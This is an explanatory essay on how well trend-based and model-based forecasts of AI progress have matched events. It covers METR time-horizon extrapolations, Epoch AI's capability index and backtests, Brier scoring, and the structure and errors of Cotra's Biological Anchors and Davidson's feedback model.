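# How Well Trend-Based and Model-Based Forecasts of AI Progress Have Tracked Events

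## What a forecast of AI progress contains and how it can go wrong

Forecasts of AI progress are claims about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or about how their use will affect economies and states by then. Researchers have published them since the 1950s. Today they come from expert surveys, prediction markets, mathematical models of the inputs to AI development, extrapolations of past performance, and written scenarios. Their reliability is hard to establish because most of the well-known ones are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that does most human work at least as well as people do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, point out that nobody could yet grade those forecasts, because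 AGI had not arrived. Anyone can, however, check the smaller claims that forecasters make along the way.

A forecast is hard to score when it gets the outcome right but the route to it wrong. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, described the next five years one by one in *What 2026 looks like*. In his story, developers train a large language model by trial and reward to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and by 2026 they use the same technique to build AI assistants that do useful work. The assistants came on time, but games had almost nothing to do with it. Companies trained their agents (programs that browse the web and operate a computer on their own) on coding, mathematics and web research, as Kokotajlo himself told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

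Kokotajlo got the milestone right but the mechanism partly wrong. A milestone is an observable event or score that a forecast says will occur by a date, and a mechanism is the causal route by which the forecaster expects the milestone to be reached. He did correctly expect developers to add trial-and-reward training to a language model. He also said that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

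### Extending a series, or reasoning from causes

A trend-based forecast extends a measured series, such as scores on a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing AI systems), without accounting for its causes. In a model-based forecast, the forecaster states what drives progress, puts a quantity on each driver and calculates a date from them. Statisticians make a similar distinction between time-series and explanatory models. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos list reasons to prefer a time-series model in section *1.4 Forecasting data and methods* of their textbook. The forecaster may not understand the system, or may care only about what will happen and not why. An explanatory model also requires its user to know or forecast the future values of every driver before forecasting anything else.

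Extending trends is the older method, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes it as probably the most common statistical technique in forecasting generally. In AI, people have applied it to the computation used for landmark systems, investment in large projects and the efficiency of algorithms. It often works, and according to *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), a simple exponential curve can fit surprisingly well, though it is not always easy to decide what to measure and which variables drive it.

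The two kinds of forecast also begin to overlap at that choice. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), the most influential model-based forecast of AI, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and then when somebody could afford it. The answer depends on how fast spending rises, how fast computation gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve, and a forecaster estimates each of those largely by extending a trend. Kokotajlo's scenario forecast (a dated narrative of linked events, offered as one plausible course) used Cotra's figures for falling costs and improving algorithms, adjusted by judgement. Trend-based forecasts, in turn, make a causal assumption, since anyone who extends a trend assumes that whatever has been driving it will continue.

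### The quantities

Training computation, or "compute", is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has grown four- to sixfold a year for the leading models since 2010. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow by an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, about every 17 months. Orders of magnitude from different sources multiply. Kokotajlo supposed that by 2025 training a giant model would take a tenth of the computation it took in 2020, and that each unit of computation would cost a tenth as much. Together, these changes would cut the cost of a billion-dollar project a hundredfold, to ten million dollars.

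Apart from the fall in the price of computation, better algorithms reduce how much of it is needed to reach a given performance. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines growth in effective compute as the increase in training computation that a developer would have needed to match a given performance without the better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew about 7.5-million-fold. Hernandez and Brown thought the 25-fold estimate was probably too low for the capabilities people care about.

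A single multiplier for algorithmic efficiency leaves out important differences. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) note in *GATE* that an innovation might reduce training compute by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for an enormous one, and that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it produces new ones. They still use the concept as a useful simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the dependence on scale explicit. If training with an old algorithm uses computation C, the new algorithm matches its performance with C/f(C), where f(C) is the efficiency gain at that scale. Quoting one multiplier therefore means choosing one value of C. If f rises with C, the multiplier appears to grow each year as developers train bigger models, even if nobody has improved the algorithm since.

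A doubling time is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. With doubling time T, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over a period t, so small differences in T lead to large differences in growth after a few years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over five years, the central estimate gives growth by a factor of about 140, while the slow end of the interval gives about 18 and the fast end about 10,000.

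The time horizon is a newer measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, a system with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the system itself runs. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace in the later data. Going from five hours to a forty-hour working week takes three doublings, which would take 21 months at the old pace, or a year if the doubling time were four months.

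### Targets that only sound alike

Two forecasters who give different dates may not disagree, because they may be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions of AGI and related terms. Some are based on ability, such as performing most economically valuable work at or above human level. "Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A system in a company's laboratory could meet an ability-based definition of AGI years before such growth occurred.

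The review therefore separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when organisations start using it widely, and when its effects show up in productivity, employment or security. The gaps between them can be long. Productivity in American manufacturing rose in response to electricity two to four decades after factories began adopting it. The gaps can also be short, because software spreads over the internet. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

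"Full automation of labour" is a different target again. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. For full automation of labour it was 2116, 69 years later. The reason for the gap is unclear. Sarma and colleagues attribute it in one place to the time deployment takes and in another to how the survey framed its questions. If framing accounts for much of the gap, even a forecaster who sticks to one target should quote the exact wording of the question along with the date.

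Forecasting platforms need criteria that somebody can check, so they tend to use a narrower and easier target than the one people have in mind. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the bar for AGI in that forecast is lower than in many common definitions.

### Four ways to miss

When a milestone fails to arrive on its forecast date, the simplest explanation is a parameter error, meaning the model's structure is sound but one of its values is wrong. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient,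 while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. Replacing 30% with 200% repairs the forecast without changing its equations.

A structural error is a missing or wrong causal relation, which changing a model's values cannot fix. Alexander also observes that Cotra left out the length of training runs. Total computation depends on how fast the machines work and for how long, so a model without run length cannot account for growth from longer runs. A modeller could raise the spending figure until the total came out right, but the spending figure would then be false. Correcting a model's structure can change a forecast more than new data does. Kokotajlo's present organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and then revised how it models the automation of AI research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements of this kind moved its median date for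 fully automated coding by roughly three to five years. New evidence from the same period moved the date less.

A forecast can also miss by chance. Someone who gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% probability should expect one of them to happen, and has made no mistake when it does. Chance especially affects forecasts of AI milestones when the deadline is the end of a calendar year and the event is a product launch that a company might delay by a month. Forecasts can also come true by luck, as Kokotajlo concedes in his remark about the years.

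The problem may also lie in the question. Some questions have no clear resolution, the forecasters' term for a ruling on how a question turned out. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews an earlier prediction about whether AI would write, from scratch, a mathematics paper fit for a top journal or conference. AI agents had by then found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The forecaster called the prediction ambiguous and judged that AI had beaten it "in spirit". Other questions are clearly worded, but the data needed to resolve them is missing. AI Futures Project could not settle whether any company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, because companies keep such figures private. A benchmark can also mislead even when the score is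 public. One study found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options in a popular test 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data.

Old forecasts can also be misjudged because the wording that circulates may not convey what the forecaster meant. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People cite this as a famous failure. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as some manual work and face-to-face service. Humans could keep that economic advantage even if machines could do every job, so the forecast may still have failed, but Simon's claim is less clear than the quotation suggests.

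These causes are hard to tell apart, because any of them could explain a benchmark score that arrives six months late. A model-based forecast is easier to diagnose than a bare trend, since a critic can compare the forecaster's figures for company spending and the cost of computation with the actual ones. This check is useful even when the forecast date was right, because errors can cancel. For example, Kokotajlo expected costs and algorithms to improve about 50% faster than Cotra did, and companies to spend somewhat less. These adjustments have opposite effects on the predicted size of the largest models, so the prediction could have been right even if both adjustments were wrong.

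### What a score measures

For forecasts with probabilities attached, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who says 70%:

- the event happens: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average and one who exaggerates to 90% scores 0.25, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Whether 0.21 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were, so the fair comparison is with a contemporary baseline, meaning what other informed people predicted at the time. A Brier score can't be calculated for a scenario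 that doesn't include probabilities.

The formula uses only the probability and the outcome, so the score does not depend on the forecaster's reasoning. Two people who in 2021 both gave a 70% chance of useful AI assistants by 2026 would both score 0.09, even if one expected developers to train the assistants on games and the other on coding problems. Adding more milestones helps only if the rival views imply different answers to some of them, and often they do not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. A person can expect rapid gains on such benchmarks while rejecting the idea that automated research will then transform everything else. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable one view made the outcome than its rival did, measures how far a correct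 answer favours that view.

A forecaster can also be scored on mechanisms by writing each one down as a separate question before hindsight makes the actual route look obvious. In 2021, for example, a forecaster could have asked, "Will developers train the first widely used AI assistants mainly on games?" Anyone who answered 60% would now have a score of 0.36 on that question, alongside the 0.09 for the assistants.

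## How extending a trend works and where it misses

To extend a trend, a forecaster fits a straight line to past measurements, first taking logarithms if the quantity grows exponentially, then continues the line into the future and adds an uncertainty interval. The forecast depends mostly on which series of measurements and which dates the forecaster chooses to fit.

### From measurements to a date

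METR's time-horizon series is a good place to see the steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For every agent, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

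p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The horizons run from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. With a starting value y0 and a steady doubling time d, the horizon at a time t after the start is

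y(t) = y0 · 2^(t/d)

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log y(t) = log y0 + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to 12 leading models and found a doubling time d of 207 days. They then randomly resampled the tasks and attempts in their data 10,000 times, refitting the line each time, and 95% of the resulting doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days.

An error in the doubling time d matters far more than an error in the starting horizon y0. The paper starts from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. Horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but they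 have doubled at nearly the same pace. Assuming they are five times shorter and double every 207 days, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon does.

Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI will reach the one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval accounts for noisy measurements, but not for the possibility that the trend changes or that the tasks don't resemble real work, which they say are the largest sources of their uncertainty.

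### Scores with a ceiling

Most benchmarks are scored as a percentage, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 20% to 50% in a year. A straight line predicts 80% the next year and 110% the year after. Forecasters therefore use an S-shaped curve, usually by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds of 20% are −1.39 and those of 50% are 0, so another year at the same pace gives 1.39, or 80%, and the year after gives 2.77, or 94%.

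The curve's lower and upper limits also need care. Guessing on a test with four options per question scores 25% on average, and faulty questions put the ceiling below 100%. For one of its indices, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate.

A quantity that doubles steadily might also be on the early part of an S-curve. Kwa and colleagues point out that exponential growth and S-curves look very similar at first, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible" to predict when a plateau will come. With a percentage, the forecaster at least knows roughly where the ceiling is.

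Individual benchmarks also make short series. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining scores from many benchmarks on one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that the distances on such a scale come from modelling assumptions, much as the step from IQ 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. So a straight line on the index doesn't prove that ability grows by equal amounts each year, but anyone can still test whether the line predicts the scores of later models.

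### One projection, checked

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-measured recent models on a larger set of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later. The table starts from 60 minutes and applies the formula with each of six doubling times.

| Doubling time | Models used in the fit | Fitted by | Projected horizon for Opus 4.5 |
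|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 150 minutes |
| 172 days | 2023 to early 2025, without the shortest tasks | Kwa and colleagues | 180 minutes |
| 143 days | 2024 | Kwa and colleagues | 225 minutes |
| About three months | 2024, without the shortest tasks | Kwa and colleagues | 480 minutes |
| 131 days | 2023 onwards, including Opus 4.5 | METR | 254 minutes |
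| 89 days | 2024 onwards, including Opus 4.5 | METR | 500 minutes |

METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729), more than twice what the long-run trend predicted. Writing for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors similarly estimated about sixfold growth over nine months, whereas a 207-day doubling time gives 2.5-fold growth.

The 131-day projection comes closest, but it isn't a successful forecast, because METR fitted that rate, like the 89-day rate, to data that already included Opus 4.5. The 207-day rate is closer to a real prediction. Although it comes from a revision of the paper that includes o3, which came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original data from March 2025 had already given a doubling time of around seven months.

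Readers of the revised paper could also have found the faster rates in 2025. Kwa and colleagues reported that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain, and that progress since 2024 might be faster. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven leading models. Their estimate from 2024 models alone shows the uncertainty, because it depends on whether the shortest tasks are included. The horizon doubled every 143 days with those tasks, but excluding them shortens the doubling time to about three months and more than doubles the projection for Opus 4.5.

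Measurement error makes it hard to say how badly the long-run trend missed. On METR's newer set of tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in 273 days, which implies a doubling time of 113 days. The doubling time would be 182 days if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, and 76 days if it was at the top. Whether the forecast fell inside the interval depends on the set of tasks. On the newer set, the long-run trend, which doubles every 207 days, predicts 150 minutes, just below the interval. On the older set, the two models' horizons were 56 and 289 minutes, and the prediction of 140 minutes falls inside Opus 4.5's interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

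### Choosing the dates, and breaks in the trend

A long window gives the forecaster more data but responds slowly when the pace changes. By January 2026, METR had added most of a year of fast-improving models to its series, yet the doubling time since 2019 had only fallen from 207 days to 196. Measured only since 2024, it was 89 days. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* describes the same change as growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A short window would reflect that change sooner, but two or three unusually good models could also shift its estimate when the underlying pace had not changed.

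A forecast that extends a trend can miss when the slope changes, as it did on the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that a line with one bend fits the index's record scores better than a straight line. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 127 that April. A forecaster who extended the earlier slope from there would have expected about 141 by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. On the old slope, the best score would not have reached 154 until mid-2027.

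The evidence for a bend is fairly good, but the bend's size and date are uncertain. Epoch had only 17 record-setting models. When it resampled the data and refitted the line, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold for the speed-up, and between March 2023 and August 2024 for the date of the bend. The method also assumes a single, sudden change, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that real accelerations might be more continuous.

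The cause is uncertain too. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. It also notes that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. Epoch's own fit to METR's data puts the change in October 2024, which fits the reasoning explanation much better. With so few data points, neither date is certain enough to establish the cause.

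### When the measure changes or runs out

Even when a forecaster extends a trend correctly, the past estimates behind it may later be revised. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and corrected or removed some of the old tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early values and higher recent ones made the trend line steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although no AI system had improved in the meantime. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so that the new line measures something slightly different.

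METR made another correction two months later. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would drop from 320 minutes to 256, almost exactly what the 131-day rate had projected. A forecaster should therefore state which edition of a series will decide the outcome.

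The longest horizons are the hardest to measure. To find a system's 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system completes about half the time, and it has few at the top of the range. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The 1.1 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR acknowledges that the set contains relatively few tasks that the newest models can't do. When a system succeeds at nearly everything, its horizon depends heavily on a few failures and the shape of the fitted curve.

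*How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks that take one to four hours, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. Since the topics are public, a company could train on similar work and raise its models' horizons, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That example is weaker than it sounds, because the two intervals barely overlap in the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces. GPT-4's ends at 9.7 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's begins at 9.5. Kwa and colleagues also explain that an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon together, so they trust the slope more than any single value. The criticism does apply to Opus 4.5, whose highest plausible horizon is more than four times its lowest.

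New data points may also come late or not at all. METR warns on its page of updated results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases.

Even an accurate trend line forecasts only the quantity it plots. Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on problems from METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. A job that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. The maintainer's time is more relevant to a company deciding whether to replace its own engineers.

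The researchers also rated the tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a resource the agent can use only once. Each additional kind lowered success by about eight percentage points. Performance on messier and tidier tasks improved at similar rates, which supports extending the trend somewhat beyond tidy problems. But none scored above 8 out of 16, and the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

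### Backtests

In a backtest, a researcher hides the later data, fits a method to the rest and compares its predictions with the hidden results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training computation, an input David Owen had also used in 2024 to forecast benchmark scores. Others first predicted a measure of general ability and then used it to predict the score. For their actual forecast, the researchers used the release date to predict an Elo rating, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers, and used the rating to predict the benchmark score.

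In February 2025 they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems, and general-purpose agents with little effort put into improving their performance would solve 54%. They warned that this might be too conservative, because the method did not account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was, if anything, slightly too high. It was a good forecast for a year of many changes, but an S-curve is nearly flat at that height, so an error of six points there can correspond to many months of progress.

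Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight curves on four measures. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. On the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, the best curve overall used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, an index made from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. The index also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, which is little data for detecting a change in the trend.

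This backtest has two limits as a guide to long forecasts. First, several other accelerating curves did about as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The eight candidates included a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and a quadratic, which stays finite. Six months of data may not distinguish the two, but their forecasts differ greatly over ten years. Second, the pair of lines benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster at the start of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

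The Capabilities Index offers a small test without that advantage. Epoch AI estimated the slope of 15.5 points a year from data ending in December 2025. In its later figures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025, which at that slope gives about 162 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. The slope from before April 2024 would have given 158. So once Epoch had enough data to see the new pace, extending it worked well for half a year. Using scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch now estimates 14 points a year since September 2024. The next check can be against its forecast for 1 January 2027, which is 170 with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

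Forecasts based on judgement were sometimes too low over the same months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) is by someone who works at METR and knows its series well. The writer published predictions for the year on 14 January 2026, and a month later those for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

### How far to trust the line

Forecasters who extend a trend don't have to estimate every driver of progress. The growth rate in METR's time-horizon trend also hardly changed when Kwa and colleagues varied how they weighted the tasks and fitted the curves. When they fitted a line only to models from 2023 onwards and extended it back in time, it agreed with the trend since 2019. Even large errors in the measured horizons would shift forecast dates by a limited amount. If every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast based on a 207-day doubling time would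 be less than two years too early.

It is also hard, though not impossible, to bend a trend towards a preferred answer. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, a forecaster hoping for fast progress could choose the 89-day doubling time and reach a one-month horizon in February 2027, while one hoping for slow progress could choose 196 days and reach it in July 2028. Those dates are about 17 months apart, but readers can see which data window the forecaster chose. A forecaster can hide a preference much more easily in a model with a dozen uncertain quantities.

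A trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. The computation used to train leading models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it can keep growing like that. They also think the recent acceleration could be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents, in which case growth will slow when the easy improvements run out. Or AI systems could take over part of AI research and make the trend steeper. The past time horizons are consistent with all of these possibilities. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and can no longer expand so quickly. That prediction may prove wrong, and it depends on reasoning about spending as well as the trend line.

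## How models of causes work, and what went wrong in Biological Anchors

A forecaster who reasons about spending, chips and algorithms can explain why a trend should continue or change, but has to estimate each of these factors. The best-known case of this going wrong is *Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Critics can now compare several of her estimates with what happened.

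Her forecast date is the year in which the computation that somebody could afford overtakes the computation required to train a transformative AI system.

### The computation required

Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took her reference points, or "anchors", from biology. Three of the six assume a neural network roughly as powerful as the human brain, trained with methods like those of 2020. For these she used the formula

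training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of its own running time. Cotra's central figure was 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of adjustable values in the network, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of the network. With α at about 0.8, a network with ten times as many adjustable values needs about six times as many examples.

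H, the effective horizon, is how long the network must run before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This might be about a second for predicting the next word, but a year or more for a long project. H multiplies all the other terms, so going from one second to one year raises the training compute required about 30 million times. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and she split the neural-network hypothesis into short-, medium- and long-horizon versions.

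The table shows the probability she gave each anchor, her median requirement for it with 2020 algorithms, and how quickly and how far she expected better algorithms to reduce that requirement.

| Anchor | Basis | Operations required | Probability | Time to halve | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
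| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with about as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 45%, shared with long horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 45%, shared with medium horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
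| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's computation would not be enough. She considered the medium horizon the most likely single anchor.

The evolution anchor became notorious for assuming that our ancestors and their contemporaries had the nervous systems of nematodes, each performing 10,000 operations a second. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of these creatures were alive at any moment. Over roughly a billion years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 operations. She said she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

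She also adjusted her estimates because nobody had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. If that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, so she gave values below 10^23 a probability of about zero and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's original probability, which is partly why she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

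### The computation available

On the supply side, Cotra estimated how much a developer would spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how much more efficiently future algorithms would use it. *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out her assumptions. AlphaStar's training run had cost about $1 million, and she thought spending could eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. Each factor grows exponentially at first and then flattens, and multiplying them gives the effective compute available in any year.

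Comparing supply with the whole range of requirements gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

A rough calculation shows where Cotra's date of 2052 comes from. Her median requirement was about 10^35 operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than AlphaStar's 10^23. Raising spending from AlphaStar's $1 million to one per cent of American GDP in 2020, about $210 billion, supplies 5.3 of those orders. Better algorithms supply at most three more under the medium-horizon anchor. Cheaper computation has to supply the other 3.7, and if the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, each order of magnitude takes 8.3 years. The total is about 31 years, which gives 2051. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores economic growth and the gradual approach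 to each ceiling, but it suggests that the falling price of computation mattered a great deal to her date.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained of this at the time, arguing that Cotra's forecast was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip, would continue indefinitely. Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the forecast and its critics, and replies that continued improvement in chips was one background assumption among many. Alexander is right that an assumption can be necessary without making the rest of a calculation pointless. But on Cotra's own values, once spending and algorithms had reached their ceilings, hardly anything except chip improvement could still affect the forecast date.

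### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's calculation, AI systems don't help to build their successors. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), kept her idea that capability rises with effective compute but added feedback from AI systems to later progress. In his model, impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and capable systems do part of the research on algorithms and chips.

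Astral Codex Ten's 2023 account of the model includes an example of how strong the loop could be. Suppose 20,000 researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. Suppose also that doublings get harder, and one takes 4 million researcher-years by the time AGI arrives. If training AGI took 10^32 operations over four months, a tenth of the same computers could run 100 million copies of it, each doing a researcher's work. Those copies would finish the next doubling within weeks.

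That result assumes the copies never have to wait for anything. Davidson allowed for waiting with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, X and Z:

output = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the importance of X, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. X could be AI labour, and Z everything AI can't supply, such as time on scarce computers. Davidson used ρ = −0.5. With that value and a at one half, output starts at 1 if both inputs do, and it can't rise above 4 unless Z grows, however large X becomes. A hundred million researchers would therefore achieve much less than one would expect from their number, though the limit loosens as AI takes over more of the tasks.

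Davidson also estimated how far AI must improve between automating 20% of work, weighted by economic value, and automating all of it. His range was one to nine orders of magnitude of effective compute, with the most weight around four. The model had sixteen main quantities and about fifty additional ones. He ran it many times, drawing a random value for each quantity from a range. The median date for full automation was 2043, about a decade before Cotra's, and going from 20% to 100% took about three years.

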